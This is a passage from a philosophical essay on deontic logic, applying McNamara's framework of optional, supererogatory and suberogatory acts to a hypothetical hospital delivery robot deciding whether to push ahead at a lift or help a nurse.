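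Phoning the colleague had the same two labels, but they seemed harmless there because a phone call is more considerate than an email, and an email was already acceptable. At the lift, though, the minimum permitted option is rude. A robot that waits its turn has done better than that minimum, so in this limited sense the label "beyond the call" is correct. But the robot has only behaved normally, and most people would find it odd to say that it went beyond the call of duty. McNamara can reply that "beyond the call" isn't supposed to imply praise, as his cases of the plotter and the Pharisee show. The reply is fair, but it means that the robot can't use the label to identify acts that deserve thanks.

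A ranking has no neutral point. Suppose another hospital forbids robots to push ahead. The robot can deliver normally (rank 1), carry the nurse's load as well (rank 2), or carry the load and also guide the patient back to the ward (rank 3). This model has exactly the same structure as the first one. Carrying the load without guiding the patient is now in the middle, so it gets the two labels that ordinary delivery had before. DWE's truth conditions depend only on which worlds are acceptable and how they are ordered, so no formula can distinguish an ordinary middle option from a kind one, or a rude lowest option from a decent one. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 don't help, because the logic uses only their order.

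McNamara notes that swapping MI with MA and BC with PS throughout any theorem of DWE produces another theorem. Reversing every ranking therefore leaves the laws unchanged, so the axioms don't determine which end of the ranking is the good one. People have to specify that, as they do the grade (+!!) in the intensive care example. DWE's advantage is that it can then reason with the order.

The label also depends on what else the robot is permitted to do. If nobody is waiting at the lift, there is nobody to push past and no load to carry, so a normal delivery is the only way to deliver on time and is therefore obligatory. When a nurse and a patient arrive, the same conduct becomes beyond the call, only because the robot could now permissibly be rude.

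A designer could mark rank 2 as the ordinary level and have the robot treat anything above it as good and anything below it as bad. DWE has no symbol for such a level, and where it belongs is a moral question whose answer the ranking doesn't determine. McNamara's later scale for praise and blame has a neutral point, but it ranks how acts reflect on the agent, not how good the outcomes are.

### A second problem with "beyond the call"

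McNamara himself found another fault in the operator and discusses it in a paper for the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). Suppose that rescuing Tiny Tim is beyond the call and fanning the flames is forbidden. In DWE it follows that "either you rescue Tim or you fan the flames" is beyond the call. It is permitted, because you can make it true by rescuing Tim, and doing the minimum rules it out, because someone who only goes for help does neither. But fanning the flames also makes it true. At the lift, "the robot carries the load or fails to deliver" is beyond the call for the same reason, and a robot that loses the medicine makes it true.

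The fault arises because BC p requires only that p *can* accompany something better than the minimum. McNamara's revision extends the ranking to the unacceptable worlds and introduces stricter operators. These require every world where p holds to rank above the permissible minimum. If the F worlds rank below the R worlds, failing to deliver is worse than the minimum, so the problematic statement no longer qualifies.

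However, the revision excludes the forbidden cases without finding a neutral point, so the verdict on ordinary delivery doesn't change. Both N worlds are acceptable and rank above the R worlds, which means that delivering normally satisfies even the strictest of the new operators.

### What the robot would have to store

To use DWE, a robot would have to store, for each world it considers, which statements are true there, whether the world is acceptable and, if so, its rank. It could then place any statement in one of the twelve positions by discarding the unacceptable worlds and checking, at each rank, whether the statement is true in all, some or none of the remaining worlds.

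The table for the lift has only eight rows, so the computation is trivial. But each additional independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of worlds. Ten such facts give 1,024 worlds and thirty give more than a billion, so a practical robot would have to generate and rank only the worlds relevant to its current task.

The robot would also need a separate rule for choosing among the permitted options, because DWE classifies them but doesn't specify how far above the minimum an agent should aim. If a designer instructed the robot always to aim for the maximum, it would give up its charging slot every time a nurse had something to carry, just as if helping were a duty. But unlike a robot with a rule requiring it to carry loads, it could still correctly tell a new porter that nobody has to help.

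Deciding where the stored values would come from is harder. McNamara describes DWE as fairly neutral between different accounts of what makes acts obligatory and what makes some options better than others. This makes it widely usable, but DWE therefore supplies neither the cut-off for acceptability nor the ranking.

In the handbook, McNamara suggests that one standard might determine which worlds are acceptable and another might rank them. If the first standard were justice, all the acceptable worlds would be equally just, so ranking them would take a second standard, such as social welfare. In the lift example, the hospital's rule that the medicine must arrive by ten would determine which options are acceptable, and the interests of the nurse and the patient would put H above N and N above R.

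A hospital's written rules would probably supply only the first of these. McNamara observes that laws are full of "must", "can" and "can't" but rarely use "ought", since they specify what is acceptable without ranking the acceptable options. The designers would have to get the ranking elsewhere, perhaps by asking staff and patients which deliveries they prefer. They would also have to settle trade-offs, since ranking H highest assumes that the nurse's relief matters more than the robot's charging slot, which might not be true when the ward is busy and the robot's battery is low.

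Some permitted options may not be comparable. Mares and McNamara also studied a weaker version of DWE that allows for this, in which sometimes neither of two acceptable worlds is better, yet they are not equally good. If H and N are incomparable and nothing ranks above either, then "the maximum involves carrying the load" and "the maximum involves not carrying the load" are both true. The robot would then have conflicting recommendations but no conflicting obligations.

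### Second-best options

Robots sometimes fail, so it would be useful to rank the unacceptable worlds as well. The same late delivery seems better if the robot waited politely than if it shoved a patient aside. McNamara argues that neither justice nor welfare is enough to rank these worlds by itself. Ranking by welfare alone might place a seriously unjust world above a slightly unjust one, although justice was supposed to come first, and ranking by justice alone would ignore differences in welfare between equally unjust worlds. He therefore ranks worlds by justice first, and ranks equally just worlds by welfare.

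A combined ranking of this kind guarantees that any world at least as good as an acceptable one is also acceptable. In the paper for Maranhão and colleagues' volume, McNamara treats this guarantee as an optional condition, because many moral theories reject it when "good" refers only to outcomes. A surgeon who kills one healthy person to give organs to five others might bring about the best outcome and still do something forbidden. The condition ensures that the best permitted option is also the best option overall. Without it, the best option can be forbidden while worse ones are permitted. A designer who ranks a robot's options by outcomes alone and takes the cut-off from a separate rulebook can't assume that the condition holds.

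A full ranking also supports conditional advice. Deontic logicians have long studied what someone should do after violating an obligation, as in Chisholm's case of Jones and his neighbours. DWE can also cover what someone should do after declining the best option without violating an obligation. For example, if you aren't going to give your colleague the news in person, which you ought to do but don't have to, you ought to phone. Parallel conditionals apply to people who aren't going to do the minimum. *A Natural Conditionalization of the DWE Framework* (McNamara 2022) begins to develop such a system.

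Conditional operators would give the robot at the lift a better description of ordinary delivery. Delivering normally is the best it can do if it isn't going to carry the load, perhaps because its battery is nearly flat, and the least it can do if it isn't going to push ahead.

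## Adding a separate scale for praise and blame

DWE has no symbols for praise or blame. It can express that carrying the nurse's load exceeds the permitted minimum, but not that a porter who carries it deserves thanks. McNamara later added a second ordering that ranks statements by how well they reflect on a person.

### The ordering and its neutral point

The ordering compares statements that are consistent with what a person, Jane Doe, is able to do. They might describe her actions, motives or character. For any two such statements, the ordering specifies whether one reflects on her at least as well as the other. It is transitive, and logically equivalent statements always share the same place in it.

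To fix the neutral point, McNamara uses a tautology, such as "the light blinks or it doesn't". This is true whatever Jane does, so it can't reflect well or badly on her. He then defines four notions:

- p is praiseworthy (PW p) if it ranks above a tautology.
- p is blameworthy (BW p) if it ranks below a tautology.
- p is neutral if it ranks level with a tautology.
- p is indifferent, as far as appraisal goes, if both p and ¬p are neutral.

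Not doing something is often neutral without being indifferent. For example, most people are not doing anything wonderful right now. This is neutral because it reflects neither well nor badly on them, but it is not indifferent, because doing something wonderful would reflect well on them. Leaving the nurse's load on the floor is also neutral but not indifferent.

To study supererogation, McNamara also assumes that nobody can be praiseworthy, all things considered, both for doing something and for not doing it, and he assumes the same for blame. He further assumes that any two statements are comparable, but he is less sure of this, because an act might mix good and bad elements so different in kind that it has no definite place above, below or level with the neutral point.

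### Twenty-one combinations

Doing something can be praiseworthy, neutral or blameworthy, and so can leaving it undone. That makes nine combinations, but the assumptions exclude the two in which doing it and leaving it undone are both praiseworthy or both blameworthy. The table below lists the other seven, with their names when the act is optional. The names with "quasi" come from Mellema.

| Doing it | Leaving it undone | If the act is optional |
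|---|---|---|
| praiseworthy | neutral | supererogatory: carrying the nurse's load |
| praiseworthy | blameworthy | quasi-supererogatory: returning a favour at some inconvenience |
| neutral | praiseworthy | supererogatory to leave undone: leaving the load on the floor |
| neutral | neutral | indifferent: the light blinking |
| neutral | blameworthy | suberogatory to leave undone: not pushing ahead |
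| blameworthy | neutral | suberogatory: pushing ahead |
| blameworthy | praiseworthy | quasi-suberogatory: declining to return that favour |

Each of the seven could also go with an obligatory or a forbidden act, which makes 21 combinations. For example, refraining from murdering the children next door is obligatory and neutral, while murdering them is blameworthy. Fulfilling a duty that takes courage might be praiseworthy. Breaking a duty might be neutral if the person, through no fault of her own, did not know she had it. The logic allows all 21 combinations, and which of them can really occur is a question for moral theory.

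In the deontic half of the system, McNamara calls p obligatory for Jane if p holds in every world that is consistent with her abilities and satisfies all the demands on her. He assumes that at least one such world always exists. The laws of SDL follow from this, including the ban on conflicting obligations.

### Scoring the deliveries at the lift

For now, we can treat praise as a formal score and leave open whether a robot could deserve it. Suppose carrying the load scores +1, pushing ahead scores −1, and delivering normally, blinking, leaving the load, and not pushing ahead all score 0. The exact values don't matter, because the logic uses only their order and the position of zero.

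The standard analysis of supererogation, which McNamara also calls the classical analysis, can now be written as OP p & PW p & ¬BW ¬p. In words, the act is optional, praiseworthy to do and not blameworthy to omit. Carrying the load meets all three conditions. Delivering normally doesn't, because it scores 0, and neither does blinking. Pushing ahead is suberogatory because it is optional, blameworthy to do and not praiseworthy to omit.

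The neutral point also separates the two hospitals that could not be distinguished in DWE. In the hospital that permits pushing ahead, the three ranks of delivery score −1, 0 and +1. In the hospital that forbids it, delivering normally scores 0, carrying the load scores +1, and carrying the load and guiding the patient scores +2. The middle option is neutral in the first hospital and praiseworthy in the second, so the formula PW p distinguishes them. A normal delivery also scores 0 whether or not anyone is waiting at the lift, whereas its status in DWE depends on whether someone is.

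With this repair, the designer still has to specify which end of the scale is good, as with DWE's ranking. The laws of the ordering also barely constrain how the scores of related statements relate to each other. For example, they would allow a score of +1 for carrying the load and −1 for carrying it while the light blinks. The designer would therefore have to enter every score by hand or find a sensible rule for computing them.

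The appraisal scores can't replace the ranking of worlds, either. Delivering normally scores 0, and "the robot doesn't deliver normally" probably should too, since it covers helping, pushing ahead and failing. On appraisal alone, then, a normal delivery is as indifferent as the blinking light, and only DWE's ranking separates them. McNamara notes that one could define a stronger kind of indifference by requiring indifference on both scales, and only the light would qualify.

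### The soldier at the fallback post

McNamara found a flaw in the classical analysis by considering dangerous duties. A soldier guarding the approach to a camp stands her ground when the enemy attacks, although she may well die. She is only doing her duty, but she deserves a great deal of praise.

Now suppose she can choose between a forward post and a fallback post. The fallback post is slightly safer for her but slightly riskier for the camp, and the group has agreed that whoever is on guard may use either. She takes the fallback post and holds it in good faith, facing near-certain death, when many people would have run away or played dead.

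Holding the fallback post is optional, because she could have held the forward one. It is clearly praiseworthy. Not holding it can't be blameworthy, or she would deserve blame for choosing the more dangerous forward post. Her act therefore meets all three conditions of the classical analysis. Yet it is the least she could permissibly do, optional only because something better was available, and it doesn't seem to go beyond her duty.

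An obvious repair is to add that the minimum must not involve the act (¬MI p). McNamara shows that this is too weak. Suppose there are two equally good fallback posts, one on the left and one on the right. The minimum then involves holding one or the other, but it doesn't involve holding the left one in particular, so holding the left post would still count as supererogatory. He therefore requires that doing the minimum *exclude* the act (MI ¬p). Holding the left post fails this test, because it is one way of doing the minimum. The revised analysis is:

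OP p & PW p & ¬BW ¬p & MI ¬p

In DWE, an act is beyond the call if it is permitted but excluded by the minimum. On the revised analysis, then, a supererogatory act is one that is beyond the call, praiseworthy to do and not blameworthy to omit. McNamara finds it ironic that defenders of supererogation had accused deontic logic of ruling the concept out, when their own definition of it needs a further deontic concept, the minimum.

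The revised analysis gives the right result for the load at the lift, but it can go wrong where the minimum is rude. Suppose that during an outbreak of a deadly disease, a porter has to take medicine to the isolation ward, at serious risk to herself. On the way she waits her turn at the lift, though she could permissibly have pushed ahead. Her normal delivery is optional because a rude one was also permitted, and praiseworthy because of the risk. Omitting it isn't blameworthy, because she might have carried the nurse's load instead. The minimum excludes it, because the minimum is to deliver rudely. The revised analysis therefore counts her delivery as supererogatory, although she has only done a dangerous duty with ordinary manners.

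McNamara doesn't discuss a case like this. The porter earns her praise by taking the risk, but she exceeds the minimum by being polite, and the analysis doesn't require the praise to be for whatever exceeds the minimum. A designer who wanted to exclude the case would need to record what the praise is for as well as its amount.

### Exceeding the minimum without earning praise

The converse case is the man who rescues an infant only to get the bomb plans he believes are in its nappy. McNamara strengthens the case by adding that the man is burned during the rescue, when he could have pulled the fire alarm and waited in safety. His plot is also bound to fail, so rescuing the infant is the best thing he could do. In DWE the rescue is beyond the call and belongs to the highest-ranked worlds, but it earns him no praise.

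Many philosophers think that morality permits people to favour their own interests to some extent, even when they could do more good by making a sacrifice. The man with the burns gave up this permission and did what was best, but for a terrible reason. His case also counts against the common assumption that giving up the permission and doing what is best is always supererogatory.

In *Are Acts of Supererogation Always Praiseworthy?*, Archer describes two acts that deserve no praise. A politician saves a child from a fire purely to win votes. A woman trying to move money between her own accounts to buy an expensive car sends it to a famine charity by mistake. Archer would still call both acts supererogatory, because he thinks the word should mean only "beyond duty". People can do the right thing for the wrong reasons, and can do wrong without blame if they have an excuse, so "right" and "wrong"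 are not defined by praise and blame. Archer sees no good reason to treat "supererogatory" differently.

An opponent can reply that it sounds odd to call an act supererogatory and then deny that the person deserves praise. Archer explains the oddness with Paul Grice's idea of conversational implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without strictly saying it. People discussing a past act usually want to know how to respond to it, so when a speaker calls the act supererogatory, listeners infer that praise is in order. But the speaker could add "though she only did it for the votes" without contradiction, which suggests that praise is not part of the word's meaning.

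This explanation is plausible. Both philosophers accept that an act can exceed duty without earning praise, and they disagree mostly about whether to call such an act supererogatory. McNamara regards exceeding the minimum as the more basic idea, since a good person deciding what to do normally asks what is permitted and what is best, not how the choice will reflect on her. Under either definition, a robot would need to record both whether an act exceeds duty and whether it earns praise.

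The separation depends on the moral theory, though. Archer points out that on Michael Slote's version of virtue ethics, the rightness of an act depends on its motive. The politician's rescue would then be wrong. A designer who accepted that theory would have to appraise the robot's motives before deciding which of its options were permitted.

### Is whatever earns praise permitted, or even required?

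The 21 combinations are useful for testing general claims about how praise relates to duty. One such claim, which defenders of supererogation often take for granted, is that whatever is praiseworthy is permitted (PW p → PE p). Accepting it would eliminate the two combinations in which a forbidden act is praiseworthy and the two in which it is praiseworthy to omit an obligatory act.

McNamara doubts it because of cases of blameless ignorance. A single parent gives a large sum to a charity for stray cats, not knowing that a stock market crash has just wiped out his savings. His children now need every penny, so he is obligated not to make the gift. But he couldn't have known about the crash and his intentions were very good, so McNamara thinks he is praiseworthy for giving.

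McNamara argues that the gift was forbidden even though the parent didn't know about the crash. A friend who had heard the news could rightly tell him "you can't do that", which would be false if he had no obligation until he learned of the crash. A delivery robot could be in the same position. If the ward makes the deadline earlier and the message never reaches the robot, stopping to carry a nurse's load might make the medicine late. Carrying the load would then be forbidden, although a porter who did the same in good faith might still deserve praise.

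A much stronger claim is that whatever is praiseworthy is *obligatory* (PW p → OB p). McNamara finds roughly this claim in Pybus's argument against supererogation. It would eliminate four of the seven optional positions, leaving only indifferent acts, suberogatory acts and acts whose omission is suberogatory. The mailwoman's rescue is a counterexample, but an opponent of supererogation would say she had a duty to attempt it.

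The two children in the burning building, Tim and Tara, provide a better test. Suppose the passer-by can save either child but not both. Saving either would be praiseworthy, so the claim makes both rescues obligatory. She can't meet both obligations, and McNamara's system rules out such conflicts. If her only duty is instead to save one child or the other, then saving Tim is praiseworthy without being obligatory, which the claim denies. The same problem arises at the lift if there is time to carry the nurse's load or to guide the patient, but not both.

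Formal systems can link praise to duty in a similar way. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) grades praise and blame by whether an agent ought to have brought something about, both objectively and subjectively (roughly, given what the agent knew). At level 1, the agent ought to have done so in both senses, and at level 4, in neither. Level 4 acts attract neither praise nor blame unless the agent ought to have brought about the opposite. Carrying the nurse's load and blinking the light would both be at level 4, as would the mailwoman's rescue if she had no duty to attempt it. This scale can't represent supererogation, though it might be good enough for tracing who is responsible when someone neglects a duty.

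The reverse claim, that whatever is obligatory is praiseworthy, also seems false. People don't normally earn praise for not killing their neighbours' children, especially if fear was all that stopped them.

### Why one number per norm is not enough

If supererogatory acts were always more praiseworthy than duties, a robot would perhaps need only one scale, running from the worst forbidden acts to the most heroic optional ones. Meinong's four classes suggest such a scale. Juruś (1994), in *Pojęcia wartościujące i deontyczne u A. Meinonga i R. Chisholma*, describes how Meinong started from the contrast between a hero such as Arnold von Winkelried and someone who merely keeps a promise. Meinong ranked acts, from best to worst, as meritorious, correct, excusable and reprehensible. He held that the more valuable a good act is, the weaker the duty to perform it.

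Chisholm rejected this ranking because small kindnesses can be supererogatory too. Lending someone a book is a favour and saving a life can be a duty, but lending the book is not the better act. Juruś agrees, but finds it harder to reject the ranking of correct acts above excusable ones, since a bad act that is better than a good one is difficult to imagine. McNamara restates the ranking in terms of praise, with neutral acts in the middle, and rejects it for much the same reason. The soldier who holds her post deserves more praise than someone who lends a book she has already read, although only the soldier was doing her duty.

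*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) proposes that praise should increase with what the agent sacrifices or risks, since people especially admire someone who risks her life. It also proposes less praise for someone who went to great trouble mainly for another purpose, when a much easier act would have achieved the good result. Neither factor depends on whether the act was required. For example, a soldier may have to give up her life to do her duty, while a robot may only have to give up its charging slot to do a favour.

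If a robot stores one number for each act and always places favours above duties, it will rank the favour of carrying a nurse's load above the duty of making the dangerous delivery to the isolation ward. If a designer then moves the delivery above the favour, the acts are in the correct order of praise, but the numbers no longer show which one was a duty. Malle's scale from prohibited to prescribed, by contrast, records demand but not praise.

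Even a separate number for praise and blame wouldn't be enough, because the score for doing an act doesn't determine the score for leaving it undone. Meinong thought it did. By his "law of omission", leaving a meritorious act undone is always excusable, which for him meant it had a slightly negative value. McNamara's counterexample is a soldier who could throw himself on a grenade, but whose comrades could do so just as easily. Jumping would be supererogatory, but he isn't blameworthy if he doesn't jump. If carrying the load scores +1, leaving it might score 0 or −1. In McNamara's scheme, carrying it is supererogatory in the first case and quasi-supererogatory in the second. For each act, then, a robot would have to store whether it is permitted, where it ranks among the permitted options, and separate scores for doing it and leaving it undone.

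*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) supports keeping several values apart in agents that learn from rewards. It argues that a set of reward functions (the numerical signals such an agent tries to maximise) fits moral categories well, because different functions can represent different moral reasons or different ways in which an act is good. But it criticises designs that rank the values in a fixed order, since the relative importance of moral reasons can change with the situation. For example, a delivery robot's need to keep its charging slot might matter less than a nurse's sore back on most days, but much more when the robot's next delivery is urgent.

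## Whether an act can be permitted and still be bad

Scoring the rude delivery negatively while permitting it assumes that an act can be both permitted and bad. Philosophers dispute this more than they dispute supererogation. McNamara notes that even staunch defenders of acts beyond duty, such as David Heyd and Mellema, have serious doubts about suberogatory ones. If the doubters are right, a hospital that allows porters to push ahead at the lift can't also blame them for it.

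### Driver's cases

In "The Suberogatory" (1992), Driver argues that the category makes the best sense of some familiar cases. Atkins and Nance concentrate on two types. In the first, which Driver calls a morally charged situation, a person has no neutral option. The train passenger is in one, because giving up the window seat would be supererogatory and keeping it is worse than neutral, though "forbidden" seems too strong a word for it. In the second, someone with a free afternoon refuses to return a friend's favour, which also seems worse than neutral but not bad enough to be forbidden.

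Driver also gives the more contested example of a woman who has several abortions simply because pregnancy would be inconvenient. The example relies on the idea that a fetus might have value even if it has no rights. Atkins and Nance hesitate to accept it because it isn't obvious to them that a fetus has the relevant kind of value regardless of the woman's attitude to it.

Other writers have added examples. Harman (2016), in *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, considers a lender who demands immediate repayment from a friend who would struggle to pay, although the lender could easily wait. Harman finds this example plausible, but is less sure about someone who refuses to donate a kidney to a dying brother, because donating might be a duty. Emmerich and Gordjin (2018), in *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?*, include ordinary impoliteness, which is the closest match to the lift. They argue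 that people have moral reasons not to be rude, but that rudeness is still permissible.

Chisholm's "offences" are often considered trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls lingering at a restaurant table inconsiderate rather than immoral, and regards such cases as morally uninteresting. It mentions ingratitude as a more interesting but controversial candidate, since many people have traditionally considered it a grave sin. But small discourtesies are most of what is at stake in a delivery robot's daily work.

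McNamara observes that the examples from Chisholm and Driver often involve someone exercising a moral right when it would have been better not to. This makes it easier to understand how an act can be permitted and still be bad. Legal rights protect a lot of shabby conduct, and if moral rights resemble them, they may protect some too.

McNamara also develops Driver's owed favours into a puzzle. Jack does Jill a small favour with no strings attached, and she says "I owe you one". If she owes him, she seems to have an obligation, but if it was a favour, she doesn't. Suberogation could resolve this, because Jill can be free to refuse to help Jack and still be blameworthy for refusing when helping would be no burden to her. But McNamara points out that DWE can also resolve it, by saying that she ought to return the favour but doesn't have to. Since that solution doesn't involve blame, owed favours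 support Driver's category less than they first appear to.

### Wrong, but not for others to prevent

Hallie Rose Liberto rejects the category in "Denying the Suberogatory" (2012). As Atkins and Nance present her argument, Driver wrongly assumes that every forbidden act violates someone's rights. A man who lets a toddler drown to save his expensive suit does something forbidden, but in Liberto's view he violates nobody's rights. The same is true of someone who tells an obese child, for no good reason, that he is fat. Liberto calls such acts "mere wrongs".

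If someone is violating a right, for instance by hitting the child, other people have a moral reason to stop him. They don't necessarily have a reason to stop an act that is wrong but violates no right, and they have a reason not to interfere with it. For example, nobody should cover the speaker's mouth, because he has a right to say what he is saying.

Liberto thinks that once the details of Driver's cases are clear, each act is either neutral or impermissible. For example, if the couple on the train say that these are their last hours together before one of them leaves for war, keeping the window seat is impermissible. She adds that philosophers shouldn't invent moral categories to avoid hard questions about particular cases, and Atkins and Nance agree with her on this point.

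But they object that Liberto has changed the meaning of "impermissible". The word normally means "forbidden", and they find it hard to believe that an act could be morally forbidden if nobody has any reason to prevent it. They accept that a reason to interfere can be outweighed, for example if interfering would provoke the person to do something worse, but they think there must be some reason. They also complain that "a reason to prevent" is unclear, since it might mean a reason to distract the person, to offer him a reward, or to break his legs.

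Atkins and Nance's other argument adapts Liberto's reasoning to eliminate supererogation. A "mere duty" would be an obligatory act that nobody necessarily has a reason to compel. On this reasoning, Urmson's soldier had a mere duty to throw himself on the grenade, and people have a mere duty to hold doors open for each other. Atkins and Nance don't believe this, but they argue that anyone who uses mere wrongs to get rid of the suberogatory should be equally willing to use mere duties to get rid of the supererogatory, unless there is an independent reason to treat them differently.

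The objection about meaning is not decisive. Many people would say that a man who breaks a promise to his wife does wrong, and also that it's none of the neighbours' business. The parallel with supererogation is harder to answer, but blame may be the independent reason that Atkins and Nance ask for. People blame the passenger who keeps the couple apart, but not a soldier who doesn't throw himself on a grenade. If only forbidden acts deserve blame, Liberto can classify the passenger's act as forbidden without saying that the soldier had a duty to die.

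### Does blame imply wrongdoing?

The principle that only forbidden acts deserve blame also yields a short argument against the whole category:

1. A suberogatory act is permitted and blameworthy.
2. Whatever is blameworthy is forbidden.
3. Nothing permitted is forbidden.
4. Therefore, no act is suberogatory.

Premises 1 and 3 are true by definition, so the argument depends on premise 2, which McNamara writes as BW p → IM p. He suspects that this premise explains why so many philosophers who accept supererogation reject suberogation, and he cites David Copp and David Widerker as recent supporters of it. By itself, the premise does not rule out supererogatory acts. Combined with the principle he finds in Pybus, that whatever is praiseworthy is obligatory, it implies that every optional act is morally indifferent.

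McNamara's counterexample involves the single parent who doesn't know that a stock market crash has wiped out his savings. This time a good friend who has helped him before needs 20 dollars. As far as he knows, he could permissibly give it to her at trivial cost, but he refuses for thoroughly selfish and callous reasons. In fact his children now need every cent, so he is obligated to refuse. McNamara concludes that the refusal is therefore permitted, but also blameworthy.

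This refutes premise 2 if people can have obligations they couldn't have known about. But a defender can replace it with the narrower premise that whatever is blameworthy is forbidden *given what the agent believed*. If refusing was forbidden given what the parent believed, his case fits this premise. If it was merely shabby given what he believed, then anyone who blames him is assuming that people can deserve blame for doing what is permitted given their beliefs, which is the point in dispute.

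Harman imposes a similar restriction on her own examples. A wife gives her husband poison, believing on good evidence that it is a cure. In one sense she should not have done it and in another it was permissible, but Harman doesn't count this as a permissible mistake, because the two verdicts depend on different bodies of evidence. As an example of suberogation, the parent's refusal has the same defect, since it isn't even optional given the facts. McNamara's reply therefore defeats the simple form of the argument without showing that any act is suberogatory. A better test is someone like the train passenger, who knows everything relevant and keeps the seat anyway.

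### Criticism without blame

A critic who won't call the passenger's act forbidden can say instead that the passenger deserves no blame, only milder criticism. Harman's work shows that such criticism exists. She defines a moral mistake as something a person should not do, all things considered, where the deciding reasons are moral, meaning that they concern other people. She argues that some moral mistakes are permissible.

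In Harman's main example, Amanda, a professor with a two-year-old, receives a student's third draft at eleven at night. The paper is due at noon the next day, and if the student fails the class he will lose his scholarship and have to leave. Commenting would take half an hour. Amanda has no duty to comment, since she has already commented on two drafts, but after thinking it over she decides that she should, and Harman thinks she could well be right. If Amanda went to bed instead, she would be open to criticism for responding badly to her reasons, but she would have done nothing bad, and it would be inappropriate for the student to resent her.

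The passenger and the impatient lender seem different. Harman takes no official position on whether suberogatory acts exist, though she believes they do, and she argues that they are typically blameworthy if the agent knows what she is doing. The person affected can appropriately resent being treated *badly*, but not being treated *wrongfully*. For simplicity, Emmerich and Gordjin use "suberogatory act" and "morally permissible moral mistake" as synonyms, which hides this difference. A porter with time to spare who doesn't help with the nurse's load might make a mistake in Harman's sense, while a porter who shoves past a patient treats the patient badly.

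Driver's later lecture rejects both ways of avoiding the category, calling the acts wrong and calling them blameless. It distinguishes normative demands from mere normative expectations, and defines suberogatory acts as violations of such expectations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horgan and Timmons (2023) draw a similar distinction. People expect thanks for a gift, although the recipient has no duty to give any. Meeting this expectation earns no praise, but failing to meet it earns blame. The same is true of the lift, where a porter gets no credit for waiting her turn but some blame for not waiting.

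The distinction between an expectation and a demand is plausible for small discourtesies, although a critic might reply that an expectation backed by blame is simply a weak demand. A patient can think badly of a porter who pushed past him while accepting that he had no claim to go first and has nothing to report. Without Driver's category, we would have to say either that the porter broke a rule or that the patient has nothing to resent.

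### How much blame can a permitted act deserve?

Another worry is that if suberogation mirrors supererogation, an act could presumably deserve the worst blame and still be permitted, just as a supererogatory act can deserve the highest praise and still be optional. Critics think this is absurd, and they doubt that anyone who accepts permitted but blameworthy acts can set a principled limit on how much blame such acts can deserve.

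McNamara answers that the definitions mirror each other whatever the degrees of praise and blame, and would do so even if every suberogatory act were minor. He also argues, from the case of the callous parent, that someone can be extremely blameworthy for an act that is permitted or even obligatory. This is clearer in a reversal of Harman's poisoning example, in which a woman gives her husband what she is sure is poison, but it is really the only cure for his illness. Giving it to him is permitted, yet she deserves about as much blame as a poisoner.

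Again, this depends on ignorance. For people who know the facts, there is probably a limit to how bad a permitted act can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that morality can't require the most extreme good acts, because goodness is open-ended, whereas prohibitions exist to rule out extremely bad acts. The encyclopedia treats this asymmetry as a reason to doubt the category of suberogation, but it seems a better reason to think that informed suberogatory acts are never monstrous. The passenger's selfishness and the porter's rudeness fall well below that limit.

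### The formal mirror image

McNamara adds a condition to the standard analysis of suberogation, to match the one he added for supererogation:

OP p & BW p & ¬PW ¬p & MA ¬p

The first three conditions are standard. The new one, MA ¬p, means that doing the maximum excludes the act. He includes it because he thinks a true mirror image of supererogation needs it. His example of the would-be bomber also gives it some independent support. The bomber's plot was bound to fail, so rescuing the infant was the best thing he could do. The rescue was optional, he plausibly deserves blame for doing it with that aim, and he would have earned no praise for leaving the child. On the standard analysis, the rescue would then be suberogatory. The added condition prevents this, because doing the maximum includes the rescue.

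A suberogatory act falls short of the best permitted option, as McNamara explains. Despite the prefix "sub", it does not fall below the permitted minimum, because no permitted act can. A supererogatory act exceeds that minimum. Because the two categories are defined by different reference points, a single line of duty with good acts above it and bad acts below it would misrepresent both.

McNamara shows that the definition of the suberogatory would be far too broad without the conditions about praise and blame. It would then cover every act that is permissibly suboptimal, meaning permitted but excluded by the maximum. Suppose his mailwoman finds one child on the left side of the burning building and twins on the right, where the danger is even greater. She saves the one child. Saving the twins would have been better, so her rescue is permissibly suboptimal, but it is also heroic, and nobody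 should classify it with taking the best seat on a train. Even someone who does only the minimum can be blameless. For example, a passer-by might direct the fire engines from the corner because she reasonably but wrongly believes that any rescue attempt would fail.

Meinong's law of omission is mistaken in a similar way. In McNamara's terms, the law is that if p is supererogatory, then ¬p is suberogatory. The case of the soldier and the grenade already counts against this. Under the standard definitions, ¬p cannot be blameworthy if p is supererogatory but must be blameworthy if ¬p is suberogatory, so the law could hold only if nothing were supererogatory. It would also make almost everyone blameworthy, since most people could at any moment be going to a hospital to donate a kidney.

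An act is also not necessarily supererogatory just because omitting it is an offence. In McNamara's example, someone hurries past a colleague in the hall without returning his greeting. That may be an offence, but saying hello back would not be supererogatory.

Mellema's categories of quasi-supererogation and quasi-offence (or quasi-suberogation) cover cases where one option earns praise and the other earns blame. For example, returning Jack's favour might be inconvenient enough to earn Jill praise, but not enough to excuse a refusal. Mellema introduced the categories partly to answer critics of supererogation who also reject offences. However, anyone who accepts that all blameworthy acts are forbidden must reject both categories. On that view, if refusing is blameworthy, it is forbidden, so returning the favour is obligatory and neither act is optional.

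### Three ways to store the rude delivery

Pushing ahead at the lift meets McNamara's fourth condition as well as the other three, because none of the highest-ranked deliveries involves it. A designer who agrees that it is suberogatory could store it in the robot as a weak prohibition, a permitted act with a penalty, or an act with its own status.

Suppose the designer forbids pushing ahead but gives the rule a low weight, so that urgent deliveries override it. The robot will usually behave well, but even a weak prohibition misstates the hospital's norms. If a visitor pushes past a patient, for example, the robot may report him for a violation. And if pushing ahead is the only way to deliver by ten, the robot must treat its delivery as a choice between two violations, although pushing ahead violates none of the hospital's norms.

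The low weight is also a poor measure of how bad the act is. Harman, following Driver, notes that some suberogatory acts are worse and more blameworthy than some wrong ones. A porter who sneers as he shoves past a frightened patient may deserve more blame than one who breaks a minor rule about paperwork. If the robot treats every suberogatory act as a very weak prohibition, it will rank the paperwork violation as worse.

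A hospital could actually forbid its robots to push ahead. Emmerich and Gordjin acknowledge the common presumption that healthcare professionals should live up to the highest ethical ideals, and a hospital might extend that presumption to its machines. Recording the act as forbidden would then be accurate for the robot but not for visitors, so the robot would have to store whom each norm covers.

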